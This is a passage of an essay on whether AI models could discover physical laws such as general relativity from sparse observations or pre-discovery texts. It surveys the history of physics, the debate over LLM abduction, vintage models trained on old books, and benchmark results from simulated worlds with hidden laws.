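titotal, a computational physicist, thinks that this failure is typical. In his view, scientific deduction needs observations on the right scale and with the other variables isolated, and no amount of intelligence can make up for their absence.

titotal's main example is two apples falling side by side. According to Newton they attract each other, but on video they fall straight down without visibly moving closer. If they weigh 0.1 kg each and start half a metre apart in empty space, their attraction moves each of them about a nanometre in the first ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of this distance, apparently because he forgot to divide the force by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls on it. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about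 160 kg, a delicate balance and a closed room to keep out draughts.

The video therefore looks like mild evidence against Newton's law to a mind that knows nothing of the earth. To keep the law, that mind would have to suppose that there is an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. titotal thinks it would prefer simpler explanations, such as that the ground pushes or pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is inside an accelerating spaceship.

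One commenter answered that any intelligent observer would assume the world continues beyond the edge of the picture, and that a planet would not be a strange guess once the observer had thought of attraction between masses. This seems right for an AI that is only listing possibilities. The spaceship also helps Yudkowsky's case more than titotal's. Einstein built general relativity on the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same inside a closed room. An AI that noticed this would have one of his starting points, though it would still be far from his equations.

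More frames would not help much, in titotal's view, because the returns diminish quickly. The first few frames show that objects exist and that their speed can change, but the 21st adds almost nothing to the first 20. He compares this to a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on, which is a huge file with hardly any information about the room. This is a good answer to the comparison between 7.4 million bits and 500, because the theoretical limit applies only to bits that distinguish between the laws in question, and almost none of the bits in a picture of an apple do.

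In the essay, titotal asks readers to study pictures of an apple and grass, then reveals at the end that they were computer graphics made by programs that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A superintelligence that deduced general relativity from them would therefore have been wrong about the world that produced them.

### What else is in the picture

Several of the better replies under the essay argued that titotal had looked at the wrong part of the image. Real apples and grass depend on chemistry, which depends on quantum theory, and a purely Newtonian universe might not contain either of them. On this view, the existence of an apple is stronger evidence than its fall. A reasoner might also start from the way light in the picture casts shadows and bends in the drops of water on the apple's skin, and work out Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity, magnetism and light,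 and then special relativity.

A webcam records very little about light. For each pixel it stores three numbers, the total brightness through red, green and blue filters. titotal pointed out that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from three numbers, especially without knowing what the filters let through. The commenter he was answering agreed that the problem would be much easier with a spectrograph, an instrument that separates light by wavelength. Physicists invented spectrographs because the eye doesn't separate light finely enough either. The exchange therefore doesn't refute titotal's main point that discovering certain laws requires an instrument suited to them.

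Another commenter raised a problem for the claim that the laws are short. To predict pixels, a program must also specify that there is a camera, that the camera is on a planet, and that the planet has apples. This description could be far longer than the laws. The commenter guessed that an ideal reasoner would therefore favour somewhat more complicated laws that made the rest of the program shorter. Someone else replied that a megabyte might cover the extra description and that a gigabyte of video might be enough to work it out. Both were guessing, since nobody has written such a program.

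A program that just stores the video and plays it back would have to be about as long as the compressed video, so it would have an extremely small weight. The serious rivals are short programs that draw an apple and move it downward at a constant acceleration. If one of these is 100 bits shorter than a program based on general relativity, it starts about 10³⁰ times as probable, and the apple's motion will never provide enough evidence to overcome that difference.

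### Would consider, or would find probable?

Much of the dispute is about what Yudkowsky meant. titotal takes him to claim that a superintelligence would consider Newtonian gravity highly probable after three frames, and general relativity fairly probable after one frame of an apple and one of grass. He admits that the passage might only mean that the AI would invent the equations, as mathematicians invent geometries with no use in mind. But he rejects this reading, partly because of Yudkowsky's phrase "under active consideration". He also writes that a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations without deducing anything.

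Yudkowsky's phrase was actually "direct consideration", and his wording mostly supports the weaker reading. He allows that Newton's theory might be ahead at the third frame, and in *Changing the Definition of Science* the superintelligence concludes only that general relativity might be worth testing. However, he introduces that example by saying that a superintelligence could reach correct conclusions from enormously less sensory information than a human scientist, which gave readers some reason to choose the stronger reading too.

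On the weaker reading, the claim is plausible but has little significance, because a reasoner that lists every short law will have general relativity on its list before it sees a single frame. Seeing the apple fall can move the theory up the list by eliminating laws under which things don't fall, but it also moves up every other theory in which things fall. On the stronger reading, the apple calculation rules the claim out unless the AI's prior already favoured general relativity.

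One commenter defended such a prior by arguing that seeing objects obey Newton's formula for gravity doesn't favor his theory over Einstein's, because the formula is exactly true in the first and approximately true in the second. The commenter also thought that general relativity might be the simpler theory for a mind that found curved geometry as natural as people find flat geometry, since Einstein's equation takes only one line. titotal replied that Newton's theory needs far fewer symbols and is much easier to compute. The commenter answered that titotal was confusing how short a law is with how easy it is to compute. For example, physicists regard the theory of the strong nuclear force as elegant, although its equations are extremely hard to solve.

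titotal then made a concession. He agreed that general relativity could count as the simplest theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew in 1915, including Maxwell's equations and the evidence that the speed of light is constant. An AI with three pictures knows none of this. The commenter, for his part, said he was deliberately not defending the three-frame claim and that it might be an overstatement. By the end, the two of them were not far apart.

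### A few minutes of video

Some people on LessWrong take the more moderate view that a few minutes of video would be enough to derive Newtonian physics, and probably relativity and quantum physics too. They argue that a program simulating relativity would be short, perhaps a few hundred lines if computing power were unlimited, and that few programs of that length would fit the video.

A few minutes of video could plausibly be enough to reveal Newton's laws of motion. It can show collisions, swinging objects and things thrown at different speeds, and a handful of rules covers all of them. Relativity is much harder. Including the night sky is one suggestion, but an ordinary wide-angle photograph is far too coarse to show the sun's gravity bending starlight. The bending is only 1.75 arcseconds for light that just grazes the sun and about 0.004 arcseconds for a star 90 degrees away, while one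 pixel of the photograph covers about 50 arcseconds.

Programs have found laws from motion data. In 2009 a team at Cornell reported one that worked out equations for swinging pendulums from tracked positions. In the LessWrong discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, one participant argued that if a narrow program could do simple things so much better than people, a superintelligence was more likely to work out general relativity. The pendulum result is weak evidence for this because the researchers had already chosen the pendulums and turned the images into coordinates. Those are among the hardest steps for a mind that starts with only pixels.

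### From webcam to text

Text removes much of the difficulty, because physicists have spent centuries isolating variables and building suitable instruments, and they have printed the results. The drift of Mercury's orbit is an example. In 1915 Einstein cited the unexplained part as 45 arcseconds per century, give or take 5. General relativity predicts 43, and Newton's theory without any additional matter predicts none. If the errors follow a bell curve, this one printed number provides about 58 bits of evidence for Einstein over Newton, far more than a webcam could ever collect from falling apples. (It provides much less against a version of Newton's theory with an unseen planet near the sun.)

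Text also gives an AI a better prior. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky suggests that Einstein learned the general character of physical laws from those already known and used it to predict the next one. An AI can study the same laws in textbooks. How far this can take it is less certain, and *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015) calls it a myth that Einstein simply followed beautiful mathematics. Still, an AI that has read all of physics starts with far more knowledge than one that has seen three pictures. titotal expects a real AI to be far less constrained than the one in his essay and thinks it could make deductions much faster than people did from the same information.

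Text is limited by what people chose to include, whereas a webcam records everything in front of it, though imprecisely. Astronomers published Mercury's drift because they had compared its orbit with Newton's predictions and knew something was wrong. An effect nobody looked for may never have reached a paper, or may have disappeared when someone averaged the data or threw out a reading that looked like a mistake. Rounding can also hide an effect, since a value printed to four figures can't reveal a difference of one part in a million.

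Replacing the superintelligence with a human-level AI weakens the argument further, although Yudkowsky partly anticipates this by writing that our own civilisation would think of general relativity if it had ten years to study each frame. The people in *That Alien Message* also have human minds, if unusually good ones, and late in the story they read a few physics papers from the aliens' version of arXiv and learn far more from the experiments than the aliens had. Their advantage is time, since half a billion years pass for them in three alien days, making them about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. Amodei's imagined AI would be at most about 100 times faster than people, and extra copies would help only with work they can divide among themselves.

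If human experts need orders of magnitude more evidence than an ideal reasoner, as Yudkowsky argues, a human-level AI probably does too. Unlike Solomonoff induction, which considers every alternative, it would consider only those it thinks of. In Yudkowsky's story, physicists in a world full of Einsteins have ten years to study the first grid, but they can't rule out the cellular automaton until the second grid arrives.

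## Have people found laws from evidence already in print?

Physicists have occasionally worked out a new law mostly from published results, and general relativity is the best example. Others have reasoned in much the same way and been wrong. Some of the biggest discoveries in physics came from measurements whose results nobody had guessed.

### How Einstein reached general relativity

By the end of 1905, Newton's theory of gravity and special relativity were both in print, and they contradicted each other. In Newton's theory, the force between two bodies depends on how far apart they are at the same moment, and if one moves, the force on the other changes instantly. But in special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same moment, and no influence travels faster than light. Anyone who had read both theories could see the conflict without making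 a new measurement. The mathematician Henri Poincaré was already trying to find a law of gravity in which the force travels no faster than light.

Einstein took up the problem while writing a review article on relativity in 1907. He first tried to adjust Newton's law of gravity to fit special relativity, which *Einstein's Pathway to the Equivalence Principle 1905-1907* (2012) calls the most natural and simplest path. Other physicists were still trying this in 1912. Einstein gave up on it because, in his versions, how fast a body fell depended on its sideways speed and internal energy. This conflicted with experiments since Galileo, which had indicated that everything falls at the same rate.

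He then made that old fact the basis of the new theory. Newton's theory uses mass in two ways. Inertial mass (mᵢ) measures how hard a body is to accelerate, and gravitational mass (m_g) measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. For a falling body,

mᵢ × acceleration = m_g × g

where g is the strength of gravity at that place. If the two masses are equal, everything falls with acceleration g, but Newton's theory gives no reason why they should be. In 1890 Loránd Eötvös had published measurements showing that they agree to about one part in 20 million, though Einstein later recalled that he hadn't known of them at the time. In 1907 it occurred to him that a person falling off a roof would feel no gravity, and that anything the person let go of would stay alongside. He proposed the equivalence principle, that within a small region gravity has the same effects as acceleration. It implied that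 gravity bends light and slows clocks.

*Einstein and Hilbert* says that Einstein had all the physical consequences of general relativity by Christmas 1907, eight years before he had its equations. This slightly overstates his progress, since the equivalence principle alone gives only half the correct bending of light. But in a letter that December, he wrote that he hoped a relativistic treatment of gravity would account for the unexplained drift of Mercury's orbit.

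In 1912 Einstein realised that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann and others had published decades earlier. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, found it for him. They looked for equations that would relate the curvature of space and time to the matter present and reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. They considered equations very close to the correct ones but rejected them. Einstein told Michele Besso in December 1915 that he and Grossmann had thought these equations violated the conservation laws and didn't give Newton's law as a first approximation. They had assumed that weak, unchanging gravity affects only time and leaves space flat. In the correct theory it also curves space slightly, which makes very little difference to slow-moving planets.

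Einstein and Grossmann published different equations in 1913, in what historians call the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory. According to Janssen and Renn's *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021), Einstein and Besso used them that June to calculate Mercury's extra drift and got 18 arcseconds a century instead of 43. Einstein kept the theory anyway, as the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Einstein-Besso Manuscript* (2010) notes. He abandoned it only in the autumn of 1915, after he found that it couldn't handle rotation as he wanted and that his argument for its uniqueness was flawed.

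He then went back to his earlier approach and presented four papers in four weeks, with the mathematician David Hilbert working on the same problem. The third, on November 18, dealt with Mercury. In the new theory, each orbit turns by an extra angle of

6πGM ÷ (c²a(1 − e²))

where M is the sun's mass, a is half the length of the orbit, e measures how elongated the orbit is, and c is the speed of light. For Mercury this is 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and 415 orbits a century bring it to 43 arcseconds. Every number in the formula was in print, and Einstein couldn't adjust any of them. *Genesis of general relativity* (2012) attributes his speed to the methods he had worked out with Besso two years before.

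*Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) examines how far a result that Einstein already knew could confirm his theory. He had wanted to explain Mercury's orbit since 1907, and he dropped the *Entwurf* theory partly because it failed to do so. The orbit therefore helped him choose the theory that it later supported, which makes it a somewhat weaker test. It is still good evidence because he had other reasons for the final equations.

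A correct retrodiction can also come from a bad theory. In 1898 a German schoolteacher, Paul Gerber, published the same formula for Mercury's drift, which he claimed to derive from the time gravity takes to travel. He used the drift to calculate the speed of gravity and got very nearly the speed of light. Physicists who later checked his derivation found it unsound. An AI that searched the literature of 1900 for a formula that fitted Mercury's drift would have found Gerber's, which was correct but came with a wrong explanation.

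Mercury's orbit did not convince everyone of general relativity in 1915 either. In 1906 the astronomer Hugo von Seeliger had explained the drift by the pull of dust near the sun, and many of his colleagues accepted this. In December 1915 Einstein wrote that there were good prospects of testing how much gravity deflects light. General relativity predicted a deflection of 1.75 arcseconds, twice his earlier figure.

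At the May 1919 eclipse, one telescope at Sobral in Brazil gave a deflection of starlight of 1.98 arcseconds, with a probable error of 0.12, and Eddington's photographs from the island of Príncipe gave 1.61, with a probable error of 0.30. A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to the old prediction, but the astronomers gave this result little weight because the telescope had gone out of focus. Some later writers suspected the astronomers of picking the answer they wanted, but others who remeasured the second telescope's plates in 1979 got about 1.55. The eclipse persuaded many people and made Einstein famous. Even so, he wrote to Eddington that December that the whole theory would have to be abandoned if gravity did not shift the colour of light.

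The literature of 1915 therefore contained everything needed to propose general relativity, but not the starlight measurements that persuaded most people.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Two other inferences from planetary orbits show how the same method can succeed once and then fail. By the 1840s Uranus was about two arcminutes, roughly a fifteenth of the moon's apparent width, from where Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton was right and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He used decades of recorded positions of Uranus to calculate where that planet should be. Johann Galle in Berlin received a letter with Le Verrier's prediction on September 23, 1846, and found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position that night.

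Almost all of this was reasoning from existing records, which already included Neptune itself. Observers in Paris had recorded it on two nights in 1795, taken it for a star, and attributed the difference between the two positions to error. A fast reader of old catalogues might have found the planet half a century earlier. But Neptune was a new object that obeyed a known law, so its discovery is evidence that people can derive new results from existing records, not that they can find new laws in them.

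In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was drifting too, by about 38 arcseconds a century more than the other planets could explain (later astronomers raised this to 43). As *The anomaly hunters* relates, he again predicted an unseen planet, this time close to the sun. An amateur astronomer soon said he had seen it cross the sun, and Le Verrier named it Vulcan. Other people reported sightings over the next twenty years, but none was confirmed, and photographs taken during eclipses in the early 1900s showed no such planet.

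Le Verrier's reasoning for Vulcan was at least as sound as his reasoning for Neptune, because the method had already worked once. An AI that had read everything in print in 1860 would probably have rated Vulcan more likely than a new law of gravity, and that would have been the right judgment on the evidence it had. Astronomers learned that Neptune existed and Vulcan didn't by searching for them with telescopes.

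### Kepler and Planck

Johannes Kepler found his first two laws of planetary motion in records that almost nobody else had seen. Tycho Brahe had spent more than twenty years measuring the positions of planets, usually to within an arcminute or two, but had published few of the results. Kepler went to work for him in 1600 and obtained the observations after Tycho died the following year. His best circular-orbit model of Mars disagreed with Tycho's positions by up to eight arcminutes. Kepler trusted Tycho enough to discard the model, and he eventually concluded that Mars moves in an ellipse. The older observations in print were accurate only to about ten arcminutes, so anyone relying on them alone would have had no reason to reject a circular orbit.

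His third law was different. It relates the time T that a planet takes to go around the sun to its average distance a:

T² is proportional to a³

In 1618, Kepler found that a planet's orbital period is proportional to its distance from the sun raised to the power 1.5. The pattern was already visible in numbers that Copernicus had published 75 years before. Copernicus put Saturn about 24 times as far from the sun as Mercury, so the law predicts that Saturn takes 24^1.5, or about 118, times as long to complete an orbit. The actual ratio is about 122. A modern program that tried simple formulas on Copernicus's table would find the pattern at once. This is probably the best historical case of a law that anyone could have found in published data, although the law described the pattern without explaining it. Shalyt and colleagues class Kepler's laws as fits to data for that reason, while noting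 that Kepler himself was looking for physical causes.

Max Planck's 1900 formula for the light that hot objects give off depended on measurements that were too new to be in print. The accepted formula, Wilhelm Wien's, makes the energy at frequency ν and temperature T proportional to ν³e^(−bν/T), where b is a constant. It fitted the data well when bν/T was large. In Berlin, Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum were measuring much longer wavelengths, where bν/T is small, and found far more energy than Wien's formula allowed. Rubens told Planck about it on a visit on October 7, and by that evening Planck had a new formula:

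energy is proportional to ν³ ÷ (e^(bν/T) − 1)

The two formulas differ by less than 1% when bν/T is 5, but Planck's gives more than ten times as much energy when bν/T is 0.1. Someone with only the earlier measurements would have had little reason to add the "−1".

Planck spent the next two months looking for an explanation. He found that he could derive the formula if he divided the energy of the vibrating charges in the hot material into packets of size E = hν, where h is a new constant. He borrowed a counting method that Ludwig Boltzmann had published in 1877, and at first he treated the packets as little more than a mathematical device. Planck had learned what needed explaining from new measurements, but he used no further data to find the explanation.

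### Discoveries that reading would have missed

In 1896 Henri Becquerel was testing whether uranium salts gave off X-rays after sunlight had made them glow. During a few cloudy days he left the salts in a drawer on top of a wrapped photographic plate. He developed the plate anyway and found a strong image, so the uranium was giving off radiation without any sunlight. Abel Niépce de Saint-Victor had already reported in the 1850s that uranium salts could darken plates in the dark, but he thought they were releasing light they had absorbed earlier. A diligent reader could have noticed this anomaly, but physicists had no theory in which atoms release energy by themselves, and nothing in the earlier reports would have led anyone to such a theory.

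Physicists could not discover superconductivity until they could make materials cold enough. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes first liquefied helium in 1908, and in 1911 his laboratory in Leiden found that the electrical resistance of mercury suddenly disappears at about 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. Physicists had published guesses that resistance near absolute zero might fall smoothly to nothing, level off, or rise again as the electrons froze in place, but nobody had predicted a sudden drop. They did not explain the effect until 1957, although they had known the relevant quantum rules for about thirty years. A capable AI might therefore have found the explanation much sooner once the effect was in print.

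The accelerating expansion of the universe was much less of a surprise to theorists. Two teams had set out to measure how much gravity was slowing the expansion. In 1998 they reported that distant exploding stars looked fainter, and were therefore farther away, than they would have been if the expansion were slowing. Einstein had already introduced a term in 1917 that could cause acceleration, and several theorists in the 1990s argued that such a term would explain how galaxies cluster and the ages of old stars. An AI reading the literature in 1995 could have put acceleration on a short list of serious possibilities, but it could not have known how bright the exploding stars would look.

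So a reader could have found an overlooked observation of uranium and a reasonable hypothesis about the universe in print, but for superconductivity only guesses that turned out to be wrong. Finding some of the laws we still lack probably also depends on a measurement that nobody has a reason to expect.

### Can language models jump?

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can't make advances like Einstein's discovery of the equivalence principle. He starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three types of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction finds a rule in many examples, and abduction guesses a cause, or a new rule, that would explain something surprising. Zahavy thinks models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He argues that neither could have produced the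 equivalence principle, because there was too little data to learn it from and a starting assumption isn't deduced. In his account, Einstein reached it by imagining what a falling person would feel, and language models can't do this because they have no bodily experience.

Zahavy is right that Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and Shalyt and colleagues agree with him that Einstein built his theory from principles, not from Mercury's orbit. But Zahavy goes too far when he treats the orbit as a minor puzzle that astronomers had put down to Vulcan. By 1907 few astronomers still believed in Vulcan, and Einstein's letter shows that he wanted to explain the drift from the start. The drift was small, but by the figures Einstein cited in 1915 it was about nine times its margin of error.

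Zahavy also argues that an AI trying to compress data, or describe it as briefly as possible, would have patched Newton's theory. This is plausible if the AI considered only Mercury. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit disappears if gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, which is a much smaller change than curved spacetime. But a good compressor would also look for a way to avoid assuming that inertial and gravitational mass are equal. They match to one part in 20 million, which is a coincidence in Newton's theory but follows automatically from general relativity. Zahavy answers a version of this objection by saying that the final theory looks simple only in hindsight, because Einstein had to go through complicated and incorrect equations to reach it. That explains why the search was hard, but a machine can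 work through such equations too.

His claim that nobody can deduce a starting assumption is true within a single theory, but physicists can sometimes derive one theory's assumptions from another's. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises a reply by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a different route. Feynman began with special relativity and quantum theory, supposed that a massless particle of a certain type carries gravity, and got most of the way by deduction. The falling observer is therefore not the only possible starting point, but this doesn't show that anyone could have taken Feynman's route in 1907, when the quantum theory he used didn't exist. Feynman also knew what answer he was looking for.

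The part about bodily experience is the weakest. In Newton's theory everything falls with acceleration g, so a dropped object's acceleration relative to a falling observer is g − g = 0. Deriving this takes one line of algebra and no sensation of falling. Einstein's leap was to suppose that the same holds for all of physics, including light and clocks. He may well have needed the mental picture to think of it, but that doesn't show that every reasoner needs one.

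Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that some leaps consist of recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, and that a good diagram can make this visible. His example is a model that looked at a figure about the lasting effects of gravitational waves. The model proposed that the mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, then checked the equivalence. Farmer presents this as one documented case and doesn't claim that models are creative in general. If his account is right, the case is a counterexample to the claim that every such leap needs a body, though the result is much less than a new law.

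Balani and Panda use Planck as their counterexample, since he needed no imagined sensations to arrive at E = hν. That seems right, but they also say he was escaping from a classical prediction of infinite energy, with no data that pointed to the quantum. The infinity played little part in his thinking in 1900, and Rubens's data prompted him to look for a new formula. They also propose, but haven't tested, that a system can invent a new axiom only if its errors carry a physical penalty, which a language model's errors don't.

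Zahavy concedes that an AI searching the literature for inconsistencies would plausibly notice that a constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. He also thinks that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and could catch mistakes like the one about weak gravity that delayed Einstein by two years. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he also concedes that models can already choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does with a diagnosis. These abilities cover most of the work that Einstein did between 1907 and 1915. The remaining step is choosing the equivalence principle, which is based on a fact that had been in books since Galileo.

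Einstein's biography can't confirm Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of that choice, or his suggestion that they could learn to jump by acting inside realistic simulated worlds. Both are predictions about machines. One direct check is the Einstein test, in which a model limited to knowledge from before a discovery tries to make that discovery. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) reports an easier test, in which fourteen models had to reject their most natural answer because the stated constraints ruled it out. Several succeeded, but the researchers had supplied the constraints, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself to treat the equal fall of all bodies as a constraint.

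## Can AI models reach laws that were kept out of their training text?

Any leading language model in 2026 can state Einstein's equations, derive them and explain why a person falling off a roof feels no gravity. This doesn't show that it could have discovered general relativity, because it has read many accounts of how Einstein did it. Its answer can be the same whether it worked out the equations or remembered them.

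A researcher could ask a model to answer as a physicist in 1905 would have, but Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, warn that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it is only indirectly related to the question. A model might avoid every modern term and still focus immediately on the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, because modern textbooks treat that fact as the key clue to general relativity.

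Researchers have tried to get around the problem by disguising old discoveries, training models only on old text, and inventing worlds whose laws nobody has published.

### Old discoveries in disguise

An appendix to *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a paper about how automated discovery systems decide which findings to accept, describes a small test of this kind. The researchers gave an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters five pairs of rival explanations and asked it which one in each pair reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. Three pairs came from real scientific disputes. One was between relativity and Lorentz's ether, and another was between dark energy and the idea that grey dust makes distant exploding stars look faint. The third concerned quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an ordered pattern that never repeats. The chemist Linus Pauling had argued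 that they were ordinary crystals that had grown together. The researchers made up the other two pairs as controls.

When the researchers used the real names, the model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. When they replaced every name with a meaningless label, its score fell to 48%, and when they also left out the figures for how well each explanation fitted the data, it scored 53%. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that, on these five episodes, the model behaved as though it was recalling the answer instead of judging the explanations.

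Among the individual pairs, the model got relativity right every time, even in disguise, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is easy to recognise whatever letters it contains. On the other disguised pairs it scored 17 and 20 out of 48, somewhat worse than guessing. But it also scored 83% on the two made-up pairs when they had their original names, and those pairs have no history for it to remember. The names must have helped in some other way, perhaps by hinting at what each quantity meant. So this model depended heavily on familiar words, but not only because it remembered the history. It is also weak by the standards of late 2026, so we can learn little about the best models from its failure.

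### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing for artificial general intelligence by giving an AI only the knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A model could not pass this test by recalling the theory from its training text.

A 1911 cut-off makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a model with a complete physics library from 1911 would already have it, along with special relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces. The model would still have to find the equations of general relativity, but even Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do that. A cut-off before 1907 would test whether a model could come up with the equivalence principle itself.

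A more elaborate version of the Einstein test covers any past breakthrough. A committee of experts picks one and assembles everything that people knew before it, while a testing team checks that the system has seen nothing later. The testers then present the unsolved problem of the day without pointing to the clues that turned out to matter. The system can ask for experiments, and a team of assistants supplies any result that people of the period could have obtained. To pass, the system has to produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. It fails if it asserts a wrong answer, so it also has to judge whether its theory is ready.

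Nobody has carried out this version of the test in full. Because it lets the system request experiments, a pass would show that text alone was enough only if the system requested none.

### Models trained on old books

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text published before a chosen date. Michael Hla built one called GPT-1900 in a project he named Machina Mirabilis. Shalyt and colleagues describe the project as an attempt at Hassabis's kind of test. Hla trained the 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, so it should know nothing of relativity or quantum theory.

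Hla prompted the model with observations that classical physics couldn't explain and asked it to account for them. In some answers it stated that light consists of definite quantities of energy, and it suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla thought the model was too small to reason properly and claimed only that it showed glimpses of intuition.

He has several reasons for caution. First, the idea of light as particles was old by 1900, since Newton had defended it in his *Opticks* of 1704. In 1905 Einstein made the more specific, testable claim that the energy of each particle is proportional to the light's frequency (E = hν). Second, the prompts helped the model, because someone who knew the answer had chosen the relevant observations from everything physicists had measured. Third, later language models helped train GPT-1900 to answer questions and also graded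 its answers. If the grading model was trained on text about relativity, the answers it rewards can push a vintage model towards relativity even when the vintage model's own training text contains no trace of it.

Talkie-1930, by Nick Levine and colleagues, is one of the largest vintage models, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. According to Yakura and colleagues, Talkie's developers used conventional software to turn scanned pages into text, because modern AI systems sometimes insert present-day facts when they read an old page. Later knowledge got in anyway. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) points out that Talkie could correctly say who was US president in 1936. Talkie also can't take the Einstein test for relativity or the foundations of quantum theory,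 because both were in print by 1930. It could be tested on later discoveries, such as the neutron (1932) or nuclear fission (1938).

Luo and colleagues took more care over contamination, their main concern. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.2 billion parameters and a cut-off of 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from the scanned books. To teach the model to answer questions, they used only answers whose words came from a passage written before 1913, apart from common words such as "the". However, a modern model, Claude Opus, wrote the first thousand questions, which people then reviewed. Luo and colleagues tested the model on descriptions of 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025, and found that vintage models predict the wording less well when the event came after their cut-off. This is some evidence that the training text didn't include much about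 later wars and elections, but the test might not detect a few leaked sentences about gravity.

A few sentences left in the training text might be enough to reveal a law. A phrase such as "gravity is the curvature of space and time" could supply most of the 27 or so bits needed to pick one theory out of 100 million. A modern preface in a reprinted physics book could easily contain such a phrase.

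### Too small to fail

A model may pass because the excluded material leaked into its training text, or fail because it is weak in general, so either result is hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice questions from school science exams. Most questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The table adds a small modern model for comparison.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
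|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | about 22 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | about 36 trillion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. Some of them probably involve facts that nobody knew in 1900, which makes the test unfair. Still, a model that does poorly on school science would not be expected to discover relativity, whatever text it was trained on. Its failure is therefore no evidence that AI cannot discover relativity, or that the books of 1900 lacked the necessary clues.

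Model size is only part of the problem. Qwen3-4B has fewer than a third as many parameters as Talkie but does much better, probably because it was trained on over a hundred times as much text. Models limited to old text can't close that gap, because no more of it can be written. The shortage is worse for physics, since scientific papers make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, although many of its scanned books are also about science.

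The language of the training text also matters. TypewriterLM and Talkie learned from English, but Einstein published his papers of 1905 and 1907 in German, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita set out the calculus he needed in French. A model trained only on English text up to 1911 lacks sources that Hassabis's test assumes it has.

The shortage of text is a problem because current language models need so much of it to learn. Reading TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens at 250 words a minute would take a person about 300 years without a break, and Einstein read far less than that. For now, the models that are good enough at physics to take the Einstein test have already been trained on text that contains the answers. The test will become much more informative if somebody finds a way to train a capable model on a small library.

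### Simulated worlds with strange laws

An invented world avoids this problem because its laws aren't in any book. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) includes 22 such worlds, each a computer simulation in which particles push or pull on each other according to a hidden law. In some, the force fades unusually fast with distance or changes over time. Others contain invisible particles or an extra dimension of space.

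The model learns at the start that the laws may differ from those of our universe, but not how. In each round it chooses where to put test particles, how fast they move, what charge they have and when to measure them. The simulator returns the results with random errors of about 5%, and the model can fit a proposed law to them. When it has used up its rounds, it submits a short explanation and a program that predicts how particles will move.

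To pass a world, a model needed a program that predicted the paths of new particles with an error below 10% and an explanation that scored at least 9 out of 10. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the explanations using a guide that people had written for each world. Wiemann and colleagues tested eleven models. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt, or about six of the 22. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7%, and none of the others passed more than 5%. Four models never passed a world. One of these is an OpenAI model that is almost certainly the one in the disguise test.

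With five attempts at each world, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 11 worlds at least once and GPT-5.5 solved eight. These figures measure what the models can propose, but somebody who already knows the law has to pick out the correct attempt. A physicist with five proposed laws for dark matter would not have that help, and choosing one at random would succeed only as often as a single attempt.

Of the two best models, GPT-5.5 did better when there were few rounds, but its pass rate stopped improving after four, while Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving up to 16. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on one kind of law early and then adjust the numbers. Both models failed mostly in worlds where something important was hidden, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension. That is discouraging for anyone hoping AI will find a theory of dark matter, though in at least one failure the model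 could have found the law by measuring at more times.

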